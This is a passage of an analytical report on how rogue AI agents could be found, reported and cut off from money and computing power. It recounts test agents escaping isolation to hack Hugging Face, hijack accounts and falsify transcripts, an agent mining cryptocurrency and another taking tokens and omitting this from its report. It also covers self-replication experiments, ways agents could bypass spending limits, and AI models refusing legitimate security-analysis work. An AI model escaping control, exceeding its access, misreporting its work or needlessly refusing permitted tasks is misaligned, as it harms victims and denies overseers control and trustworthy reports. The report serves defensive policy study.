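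In all four cases, companies acted within about two weeks of a public outcry or demand, but their reasons varied. Zach Marzouk's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer* reports that GoDaddy dropped the Daily Stormer after a public outcry over an article insulting Heather Heyer, a woman killed while protesting against the far right in Charlottesville. GoDaddy gave the site 24 hours to find another provider. Cloudflare dropped it later that week, and Prince told his staff in an email that he had woken up "in a bad mood" and decided to throw the site off the internet. He added in the same email, quoted in Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*, that no one should have that power.

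The amount of notice also varied. Cloudflare told 8chan on a Sunday that service would end at midnight. AWS gave Parler roughly a day, and Parler later sued. The owner of Kiwi Farms wrote on Telegram that Cloudflare had blocked his site "without discussion", according to BuzzFeed News. If that is true, Cloudflare skipped the notice it says it generally tries to give, though warning a site full of active threats might have made the threats worse.

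How long a customer stayed offline is a poor measure of how much power the company that dropped it had. Parler lost its host and had to find new machines for its whole service and its data. The Daily Stormer had lost GoDaddy and Google as well as Cloudflare's protection, yet by Cloudflare's account it was back quickly. 8chan at first lost only Cloudflare's protection, but it stayed offline longer than Parler. It had expected "some downtime" of a day or two, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For ‘Cesspool Of Hate’ 8Chan After El Paso Shooting*. It quickly found a replacement for Cloudflare, but that company rented its machines from another one, which withdrew them. A customer that moves to a small supplier can therefore still be cut off by that supplier's own suppliers.

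### Where dropped customers go

Cloudflare did not expect its cut-offs to keep sites offline. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince wrote that the Daily Stormer had quickly returned through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, and that the site boasted of having more readers than ever. He predicted that dropping 8chan would solve Cloudflare's own problem but not the internet's.

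Kiwi Farms is the best-documented case. Just after Cloudflare blocked the forum, people could still reach it through a Russian domain, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare blocks trans harassment forum Kiwi Farms following escalation of 'targeted threats'*. The site then went down again, and its dark web copy soon became inaccessible too. *No Easy Way Out* found that the forum eventually returned to the open web by routing its traffic through other internet providers, and became stable after a second recovery in October 2022.

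The most determined private effort against a single website made it unstable for weeks but failed to keep it offline. The forum had a decade of growth, more than ten million public posts, and an owner who devoted himself to restoring it. Few sites have all three. Nobody studies the small sites that never come back, and the press rarely covers them, so famous cases probably make cut-offs look less effective than they are.

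A site's users can also move elsewhere when the site itself doesn't return. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that after a major site for sexual deepfakes disappeared, as a new US law was approaching, posts and requests rose on two other websites and on the forum 4chan, and the growth lasted. On one of the websites, activity had begun to rise before the shutdown, so the shutdown can't explain all of the increase there.

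Police action against DDoS-for-hire services, which attack websites for a fee, had a more encouraging result. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) measured two waves of domain seizures. After the first, daily visits to the seized domains fell from between 20,000 and 25,000 to about 2,500 within two weeks. This partly reflects users moving to new domains, since some of the services came back under other names. The number of attacks is a better measure, because it counts what customers did wherever they went. In one dataset, the study's statistical model has a coefficient of −0.4991 for the first wave. As the model works on a logarithmic scale, this means that weekly attacks changed by a factor of

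$$e^{-0.4991} \approx 0.61$$

or a fall of about 39%. The uncertainty is large: the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3% to one of about 62%. The second wave had no detectable effect.

The difference from Kiwi Farms may be due to the customers. People who want to pay for an attack can lose interest when the service disappears or when they fear the police, while members of a long-standing forum have reasons to follow it. The police also acted against many services at once, leaving customers fewer alternatives. A cut-off by a single company doesn't make customers fear the police or remove the other services they could use.

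"Bulletproof" hosts, which advertise their indifference to complaints, make it easier for a dropped customer to move. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026) studied advertisements for such infrastructure on the messaging service Telegram and found that one community accounted for 50.3% of the messages. Its large share of the advertising doesn't necessarily make that community a good target for investigators. The study didn't test whether the hosts would keep a customer online under pressure, and several sellers may depend on the same supplier without saying so.

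A customer with enough warning can move before the cut-off happens. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September, seven weeks later, Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, so by that account the cut-off didn't deprive it of the recordings.

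Microsoft took weeks partly because it had promised not to read its customers' data. Its reviewers relied on Microsoft's business records, which showed how much storage the customer was using and where, and on the journalists' findings. AWS makes a similar promise, with exceptions for running the service and obeying the law. So although a host can switch off a machine in seconds, it may still need outsiders to identify the right one.

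## How a rogue agent would be recognised and reported

A blockchain records addresses and a host records accounts, but neither record shows whether a person or an AI agent is using them, or whether anyone still controls the agent. Someone has to work this out and tell a company that can act. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face shut them out in a little over two days. It took another week to find out whose agents they were.

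### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, on machines it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and searched Hugging Face for anything that might help them pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the only account of what OpenAI noticed, and when, is its own.

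The following timeline combines OpenAI's August technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later report. Times are UTC.

- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd traffic on its research network. Responders trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run, which are using an internal server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
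- **5 July.** The server has failed, and responders find signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. Testing resumes on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents reach the internet and start a new message board.
- **9 July.** Agents begin to misuse customers' accounts and applications at other companies.
- **11 July.** The break-in at Hugging Face begins. It is a Saturday.
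- **13 July, 14:14.** The agents take their last recorded action, after Hugging Face has cut off their network access.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July, 12:03.** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Responders begin to stop the tests at 17:37.
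- **20 July.** The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible.
- **21 July.** OpenAI says so publicly.

Hugging Face seems to have acted quickly once it understood what was happening. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so on Monday, the day it cut the agents off. Several of its security systems had raised signals before that, but nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

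By 16 July Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI system, because thousands of actions had come from a swarm of short-lived machines. It didn't know which model was involved. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work on safety grounds. It then used an open model on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

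Matching Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's identified the culprit, which even a complete analysis of Hugging Face's records alone might not have done. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at another company, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

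The companies might have made this match on 17 July if OpenAI had asked about more than its own data, or if Hugging Face had sent its customers a list of suspicious accounts and server names. That assumes Hugging Face had already found the server name, and when it did so isn't public. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, dates the first contact to around 20 July. Both dates can be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about who was responsible. Reuters also reports that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything, so that alert did not lead quickly to the machines' owner.

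On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders correctly linked the suspicious traffic to the agents but let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says its incident leaders did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

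On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. During that time, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI owned the tests and could have stopped them at any point, so the delay came from working out what was happening and deciding what to do.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines a model's actions and written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement after studying the incident. The agents also tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, always on a small scale. A monitor that relies on such records would be less useful against agents that falsified them more thoroughly.

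### Accounts that belonged to other people

A company that looked only at its own customer records would have had trouble spotting these agents, because they worked through real customers' accounts. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had misused four accounts at four outside services, not counting accounts at Hugging Face. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two.

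The storage account was at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". A credential belonging to one of the company's users had already leaked publicly, and the agents used the account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had harmed the company's systems.

The relay was probably an application that a customer ran at Modal, a cloud host. According to Modal, the customer had built it to run code submitted by anyone on the internet, without a login. Modal's platform was not breached. To Modal, a stranger running code there would have looked like normal use of the application. If Modal had noticed something odd, its records would have pointed to the customer.

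| | What alerted it | What it shut off | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own AI-assisted alerts, apparently around 13 July | The agents' access and the stolen credentials; it also rebuilt affected machines | Law enforcement, then the public on 16 July |
| OpenAI | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | The test, 22 administrator accounts and 311 message stores; later the models | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July, other services afterwards |
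| Modal | Not stated | No shutdown reported | The press on 28 July |
| Organization 1 | Not stated | OpenAI arranged the removal of the agents' files | Not stated |

Modal's confirmation came fifteen days after the attack ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI said it was still notifying the owners of other services. Some of those owners may therefore have learned about the misuse after the agents had stopped, too late to interrupt the attack by blocking an account.

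Finding all the copies took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified. These were OpenAI's own models on its own machines, and an outside host would know even less about where to look for other copies.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

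*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from researchers working with Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME that was detected differently. During ROME's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning, so the researchers checked the alert times against the training logs and found that they coincided with ROME using tools and running code. Without being told to, ROME had diverted processors meant for its training to mining.

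This account is a few paragraphs long and comes from the developers. If their interpretation of the logs is right, it shows that an agent may start mining without being told to, but not that ROME could spend the proceeds or use them to keep itself running.

The ROME team had an easier job than Hugging Face because it had both the firewall alerts and the agent's logs. Hugging Face could see the attack but not the logs of the company running the agents. In both cases, the first clue was network activity that security systems already look for, whether a person or a program is behind it, rather than a payment or a wallet.

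An agent that rented a server, sold blog posts and paid its bills might never set off such an alarm. Honest customers sometimes get caught by mistake. When Google acted against accounts suspected of abuse, reportedly cryptocurrency mining in particular, it also took down Railway.

A company often doesn't need to know that it is dealing with an AI. Hugging Face shut out the agents before it knew whose they were, and Tether froze the stolen Binance funds before anyone had publicly named the thieves. If an agent steals or attacks, evidence of the theft or attack is enough to act on. Identifying it as a rogue agent matters more if it has broken no rule the company normally enforces, or if other copies will carry on after the first takedown.

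### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could use it to look up information such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions. A host could then find out with one call whether an agent's operator still had control of it.

Parts of this exist already. Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare supports, works in three steps:

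1. The operator of an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them.
2. The agent's software signs each request to a website with the other, secret key.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses a similar approach to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries that went live on Ethereum in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent and link it to a description and a wallet, but doesn't require them to name a responsible person.

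These systems are optional, and no major jurisdiction is known to require every agent to carry an identifier. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST had only a concept paper on how organisations might identify agents and control their access. A universal identifier that hosts, issuers and exchanges all check remains a proposal.

An agent outside anyone's control has no operator to give it an identifier or keep its registration up to date. If it already has an identifier, it can stop using it, create new keys within seconds, or use someone else's. The agents in the July attack found valid credentials for 14 Hugging Face users, and could have passed as those users in a system that checked only credentials. The agents also had names of their own. The one that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, which helped other agents coordinate with it but would not have helped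 Hugging Face identify who was responsible.

Identifiers would help more with agents that still have an operator. Many of OpenAI's research programs shared one credential for the internal server that became the message board. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which agent had done what. A host could also clear an identified, well-behaved agent quickly and spend more time checking the others.

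A host could go further and refuse any agent without an identifier, but it would first have to tell an unlabelled agent from a person or an ordinary script, which is the original problem. The only sure way to avoid that problem is to demand identification from every customer.

### Registering a wallet to a person

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) makes a related proposal called identity binding, which would link an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. For a wallet, the owner could prove control by signing a message with the wallet's secret key, and a registry could then record the owner's name next to the address. An issuer that received a complaint would know whom to ask before freezing anything.

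At the end of 2026, wallets are linked to identified owners mainly at exchanges, which are supposed to identify their customers. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have also required exchanges to assess whether a self-held wallet belongs to the customer when a transfer to or from it exceeds €1,000. A general register of agents' wallets is only an idea. Anyone can create a self-held wallet without giving a name, and an agent could pay a host that accepts USDT without either wallet appearing in a register.

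Stablecoin issuers could technically enforce registration by letting only approved addresses send tokens. That would stop an unregistered agent from spending them, but it would also stop everyone who holds the tokens in an unregistered wallet today. The registered person might also be a front, like the young woman from Myanmar whose Binance account moved $2 million. And a register can't show when a wallet has changed hands. If an agent escaped its owner's control and kept the secret key, the owner's name would still be on the register, and the issuer would depend on the owner to report the loss.

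### Channels for reporting an incident

The July response relied on a public blog post, a customer's inquiry and direct contact between security teams. The reporting of the software flaw worked well. OpenAI found the flaw on 5 July and reported it to the maker of the server software the next day, because the security industry has an established practice for such reports. No comparable routine exists for telling a host or an issuer that an escaped agent is using a particular account or address.

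Some existing channels cover part of the reporting route. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the last three of which are also major cloud hosts, but no stablecoin issuer or exchange. Beacon Network connects exchanges with investigators, but it tracks stolen and other illicit funds, so it might miss an agent that earned its money legally.

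Developers also have to report some incidents to governments. A California law in force since January 2026 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July attack did not. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It is arguable whether that part would apply to the July attack, because it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines may suit a regulator, but they can be too long to help stop a theft, since the Binance thieves converted $786 million in about an hour.

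OpenAI is building a faster internal process and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June by making a pause the default when staff are uncertain. The plan also mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline.

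A shared channel between laboratories, hosts and payment companies would have to carry details that the recipient can search for. In July these were credentials, a server name and an account. For an issuer they would be wallet addresses. The recipient would also need a person to call at the laboratory and a way to confirm that the report is real, since a false one could get a competitor's server switched off or its money frozen. If an agent ran on a model that anyone can download, there might be no laboratory able to recognise it, and the first report would then have to come from a victim or a host.

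## How far freezes could starve a rogue agent of money

Once someone reports a rogue agent's wallet address, a stablecoin issuer can freeze any of its own coins held there. Whether the agent can keep operating depends on how much it kept at that address, how quickly it earns more, and what else it can pay with.

### What an agent earns and spends

An agent's surplus is its revenue minus its running costs. Qu and colleagues cite revenue of $200 a week for a blogging agent and costs of $168 a week for another system. Together, these figures would give a surplus of less than $5 a day.

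Qu and colleagues also mention agents that complete freelance projects in animation, game development and architectural design, and agents that trade shares and cryptocurrencies. In some benchmarks the agents' work was worth more than it cost to produce. But most of these tests set one isolated task at a time. An agent that supports itself has to find customers and pay bills week after week, on platforms that check identities and ban automated accounts. The tests fall far short of showing that agents can do this, a shortfall Qu and colleagues call an "evidence gap".

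The best-known agents with money of their own got it from novelty tokens instead of paid work. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe a chatbot, usually called Truth Terminal, whose wallet contained a token associated with it. The chatbot promoted the token, and the value of its holding rose to more than $1 million. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, agents issue tokens to cover their running costs and create successor agents. Some agents survived and others died out under market pressure, according to research cited in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most have only one source of income. A token holding worth $1 million on paper may also raise far less, since selling much of it would push the price down.

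Agents can also waste what they earn. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested how well 12 models spent a client's money on information for financial decisions. Nine of them fell for a seller's trap at least once, and estimated waste ranged from $21.0 to $70.8 per $100 spent. If an agent earns $150 a day and needs $60 worth of useful data and model output, it has to spend about $76 at the lowest rate of waste, which leaves $74. At the highest rate it has to spend about $205, so waste turns its surplus into a loss. The test came from a company's research team and covered only one kind of purchase, so the rates may not apply to other spending.

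An agent might steal money instead of earning it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a small case that OpenAI reported. In June 2026 a research model needed test tokens, which had no monetary value, for a programming task and spent some from someone else's account without permission. Its final report did not mention where the tokens came from, and OpenAI discovered this only three months later. A victim who had lost real money would probably notice sooner, and theft would give an issuer a clear reason to freeze the proceeds.

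### How good is the evidence for "unstoppable" agents?

Much of the argument that money could make an agent hard to stop comes from two papers, one by Qu and colleagues and one by Marino and Juels. Neither team built or observed an agent that supported itself for long.

Qu and colleagues show that agents can hold wallets and do some paid work, and that some sellers of servers and model access take cryptocurrency. They infer that someone could soon combine these into an agent that earns money and pays for its own servers and model access. They answer the objection that cloud providers and governments would prevent this by arguing that central control affects how common such agents are, not whether they exist. That is probably right, but it leaves open how long any one agent would last. They also propose using an agent's assets to cover liability for the harm it does, for example by freezing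 or seizing its funds, so they don't regard its money as beyond reach.

In a position paper with no experiment, Marino and Juels argue that a bank can halt a payment or freeze an account but nobody can do so on a blockchain, so a harmful agent could keep paying for what it needs. They write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", which is generally true of bitcoin and ether but wrong for USDT and USDC, as they acknowledge later. They suggest that platforms able to freeze funds could ask for proof of human approval, such as a biometric check, when a payment looks anomalous. This would harm an innocent user less than a freeze, but Tether would have to add such a step to the USDT contract.

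Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field of crypto and AI in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic research group. They call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". These agents may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape and copy itself.

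The experiments that Allen and colleagues cite support only part of this. In one, models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In another, models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves elsewhere, such as renting a server, but not the whole process, and they struggled especially with identity checks. Allen and colleagues conclude that copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". They relied on tests of earlier models, so this may not hold for the newest ones. They describe how to detect and shut down an unstoppable agent as an open research question.

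They also argue that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. A wallet lets it pay without anyone's approval, but whoever runs its servers can still switch them off. Juels co-wrote the 2025 paper and co-edited the review, so the two are not independent assessments of the risk.

### Who can stop which funds

Money in an account at an exchange, a bank or a freelance platform is the easiest to freeze, because the company holds it. An agent would normally need an account in a person's name. The company can lock that account because of a false name or a complaint from the real owner, without learning that an AI was using it.

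Some companies offer wallets for agents, with rules about what the agent may spend. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends spending caps, lists of approved recipients, human approval above a set amount and a way to withdraw the agent's authority in an emergency. Circle sells a wallet along these lines. According to its documentation (*agent wallets*), the user keeps custody, and the agent has spending limits and never sees the parts of the secret key. Circle can't move the money without the user, but it screens transfers for sanctions and can still freeze the USDC.

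Circle has demonstrated such a wallet with an agent called Steve, which can hold, spend and earn USDC within limits its builder sets. Coinbase offers AgentKit, a toolkit for building agents with wallets. How much control a company or an owner keeps depends on who holds the key. If a developer gives the key to the agent, the wallet is effectively self-held.

The limits only help if the agent can't change them. To change a limit, Circle requires a one-time passcode that it emails to the account owner. But personal agents often have access to email, as *I-HITL* (2026) points out, so the passcode may not keep an agent from raising its own limit. Allen and colleagues also propose "circuit breakers", which would automatically suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spent much faster than usual. Someone has to set up all these controls before the agent escapes. After that, there may be no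 owner left to adjust them, and the wallet company or the issuer would have to stop the money.

Only the issuer can block transfers of stablecoins from a self-held wallet. Some agents run inside a sealed part of a processor that creates the secret key and hides it even from the person who launched the agent, so a court couldn't get at the money by ordering that person to hand over the key. Tether could still freeze the USDT, destroy it and issue replacements to someone else, because none of these steps requires the key.

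To freeze an agent's funds, an issuer needs a reason as well as a wallet address. Theft is reason enough, but an agent that sells blog posts may receive only legal payments, and no widely used rule requires an issuer to freeze a program's earnings simply because nobody controls the program. Tether might act on an informal request from the police. Circle's stated policy is to wait for law enforcement or a court, which would make a freeze slower unless the agent had also broken a law that an officer could cite.

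A freeze generally cannot reach bitcoin or ether in a self-held wallet, apart from special cases such as the ether on Arbitrum. It also cannot reach money the agent has already spent, and a server the agent has paid for in advance will keep running unless the host intervenes. Whether a novelty token can be frozen depends on whether its creators included a way to block transfers.

The law can do little about these funds either. Allen and colleagues explain that US regulation has mostly applied to companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, not to people who merely use it. They add that if no human directs an agent's payments, it is unclear whom the authorities could pursue.

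### A simple survival model

The following model is only an illustration, and most of its numbers are invented. Suppose an agent has a surplus of s dollars a day. An issuer freezes its wallet f times a day on average, and takes a balance of B dollars each time. The agent loses fB dollars a day to freezes, so it survives on average if

$$s > fB$$

or, put differently, if freezes come less often than once every B/s days. An agent with a surplus of $50 a day and $1,000 in its wallet can bear one freeze every 20 days. If it holds only $200, it can bear one every four days. The table adds an agent with the surplus of about $4.57 a day implied by the blogging and running-cost figures.

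| Surplus per day | Balance lost in each freeze | Freezes the agent can bear |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,000 | One every 20 days |
| $50 | $200 | One every 4 days |
| $4.57 | $1,000 | One every 219 days |
| $4.57 | $200 | One every 44 days |

So freezes hurt an agent with a large reserve more than one that spends money about as fast as it earns it. They also hurt an agent with a thin margin, and the little evidence on earnings suggests that margins are thin.

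Freezing small balances takes a lot of work and locks up little money. If 100 agents each earned a surplus of $50 a day and kept $200 in a separate wallet, issuers would need to make 25 well-aimed freezes a day to offset the surplus. In 2025 Tether blacklisted about 11 addresses a day on Ethereum and Tron for all suspected offences. The 25 freezes would lock up only $5,000 a day, and someone would have to find each new wallet first.

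Freezes work much better against thieves with large sums. After the Binance theft, four issuers initially froze $2.67 billion, and the thieves had no daily income to replace it. But a thief who still has bitcoin can leave it untouched for years, while an agent that pays for its computing power has to keep spending, so it exposes less money to a freeze at a time, but more often.

The model leaves out several things, and they don't all favour the same side.

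An agent may not be able to keep its balance as low as $200. *AgentBank* (Xiang et al., 2026) points out that an agent's spending comes in bursts, and its wallet has to hold enough for the largest one. If a host wants $600 in advance, the agent must first accumulate at least that much. A freeze just before it pays would lock up 12 days of surplus at $50 a day. Xiang et al. propose a shared reserve to reduce the amount of idle money. If that reserve were in stablecoins, an issuer could freeze it too, but the freeze would also affect every other agent that relied on it.

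Timing matters as well as the average. Suppose freezes arrive at random, once every 20 days on average, and the agent holds $200. It needs four days to rebuild its balance after a freeze. The chance that another freeze comes within those four days is

$$1 - e^{-4/20} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. If a large bill came due at that point, the agent might fail even though it could afford this rate of freezes on average. On the other hand, an agent whose customers pay before its bills arrive could lose all its savings and still keep running. The freeze stops it from growing but doesn't necessarily shut it down.

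A freeze can also cut income, since any USDT that customers keep sending to the frozen Ethereum address gets stuck there.

How a freeze affects several copies of an agent depends on how they share money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: separate wallets, one wallet shared with the developer, and private wallets from which each copy pays a kind of tax to the developer. If ten copies keep $200 each in one wallet, a single freeze locks all $2,000, whereas an issuer would need ten freezes if the wallets were separate. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first, because developers profit from them. If such agents later escaped their developers' control, those with a shared wallet would be easier to starve of money than fully independent ones.

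### Refusing an agent's payments

An agent may be more vulnerable to freezes when it spends its money than when it stores it. Allen and colleagues report that agent payments run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, because a token that tracks the dollar makes prices predictable. According to *Scaling laws of Stablecoin Transactions* (2026), USDT and USDC make up around 80% of the stablecoin market, so their issuers, Tether and Circle, can block much of the money that agents are likely to use. Much of the rest can be frozen too, since the issuers of RLUSD and USD1 also froze tokens after the Binance theft.

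The companies that process agents' payments are another possible chokepoint. Many agents pay through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments through 30 processing services, totaling $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Coinbase handled almost two-thirds of the payments, by both number and value. If Coinbase refused a flagged wallet, the agent would lose the most widely used service but could still try the other 29.

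Some x402 payments may not come from AI agents, since ordinary programs can use the protocol too. Even counting all of them, the total is less than 2% of the stablecoins frozen just after the Binance theft. The known market for these payments is still so small that the dominance of stablecoins and of Coinbase may not last.

Customers and platforms can stop an agent by refusing to deal with it, even if nobody freezes its funds. Suppose it earns $90 a day and spends $40, which leaves the surplus of $50 used above. If customers responsible for more than 56% of its revenue refuse to deal with it, it can no longer cover its costs. A ban from a freelance platform could cut off that much revenue at once. The agent can create a new wallet in seconds, but a new account with good reviews and a verified identity is much harder to get.

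Sellers can refuse the agent's money as well. Qu and colleagues name a few services that accept cryptocurrency for model access and call cloud services that accept it "emerging", but they don't say what share of the market these services make up. Most sellers of computing power probably want ordinary money or stablecoins. An agent that holds bitcoin would then have to exchange it before paying them, which would give the exchange or the stablecoin's issuer a chance to stop the money. Marino and Juels likewise think control remains possible at the points where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, goods or services.

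They also warn that some exchanges barely check their customers, and that people increasingly spend stablecoins without going through an exchange. Exchanges can't block that spending but issuers still can, so freezes by issuers may become more important as it grows.

Merchants have little reason to look closely at a payment of 32 cents. Software could compare the sender's address with a list of flagged ones, but someone has to add the agent's address to the list, and the merchant has to choose to check it. The agent also doesn't need most sellers to accept its money. One reliable host and one source of model access might be enough, unless those suppliers depend on another company that objects.

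Freezes and refusals together could therefore raise a rogue agent's costs and might bankrupt one with a thin profit margin, especially if it keeps its reserves in stablecoins. They are less likely to stop a large number of agents that are cheap to run, earn money legally and hold little of it. They also would not shut down an agent that gets its computing power without paying, because it doesn't need money to keep its servers running.

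## How far hosts could take away a rogue agent's computing power

Even an agent that steals its computing power needs a machine, and whoever controls that machine can switch it off. The effect of a takedown depends mostly on how soon someone finds the agent and how many copies are running elsewhere.

### Where an agent gets computing power

An agent can rent servers, use a model that a company runs, or hijack other people's machines and accounts. It can also combine these, for example by running its own program on a cheap rented server and sending each question to a model run by OpenAI or Anthropic.

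| Source | Who can withdraw it | What the agent needs to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server | The host | A copy of its files and another host |
| Access to a company's model | The developer, by revoking the key that identifies the customer | Another key, or another model |
| Hijacked machine or account | The victim or the victim's host | Another machine or account to break into |

The developer of a closed model has the most control over an agent that runs on it. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and nobody can run the model without them. If the developer keeps the weights secret, every copy of the agent depends on the developer, or on a cloud company working with it, to run the model. Agents that use an open-weight model don't have this dependence, because anyone can download its weights. An agent that loses access to a closed model could switch to an open-weight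 one, though it would probably become less capable.

A host can immediately shut down a server that a rogue agent is renting. If the agent has hijacked someone else's machine, the owner has every reason to act but must first notice the intrusion.

### What one copy costs to run

A useful open-weight model no longer needs a large data centre. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100s, which are faster. In at least some attempts, both models broke into a poorly protected server and installed a working copy of themselves there.

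Rents for these processors vary between hosts and change often, so the price used here, $1 to $3 per processor-hour, is an assumption. At that price, running one processor all month (730 hours) costs $730 to $2,190, and running two costs $1,460 to $4,380. The blogging agent that reportedly earned $200 a week would take in about $870 a month, enough to rent one processor at the bottom of the price range but not two.

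Several copies of an agent could share one processor, because a model can answer many requests at once. Sharing would lower the cost per copy, but it would also let a host stop them all with a single takedown.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that rent servers with bitcoin and copy themselves without further human help. The programs were tested on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the market for rented servers. The test shows that the software and its economics can work, but no real host had a chance to refuse a customer or switch off a machine. The programs were meant to deliver files, which takes much less computing power than running a capable language model.

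### What stolen model access shows about detection

Criminals already run AI models at other people's expense, a practice Google's researchers call LLMJacking. These cases are the best evidence of how quickly victims notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year.

Some victims faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations' totals reached $1 million "before access was revoked", according to a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs, roughly $2 a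 call.

In eight hours, the thief used computing power that would have cost a paying customer nearly $1 million. Eight hours is a fast response for an abuse desk. Revoking a key is quick, so most of the loss must have built up before anyone noticed or decided to act.

A frugal agent would be much harder to notice. The system that Qu and colleagues mention costs $168 a week, so it would add $24 a day to a victim's bill. Some thieves ran up $100,000 in a day, more than 4,000 times as much. A large company might not notice an extra $24 a day for months. The known cases also overstate how well detection works, because thefts that nobody notices aren't reported.

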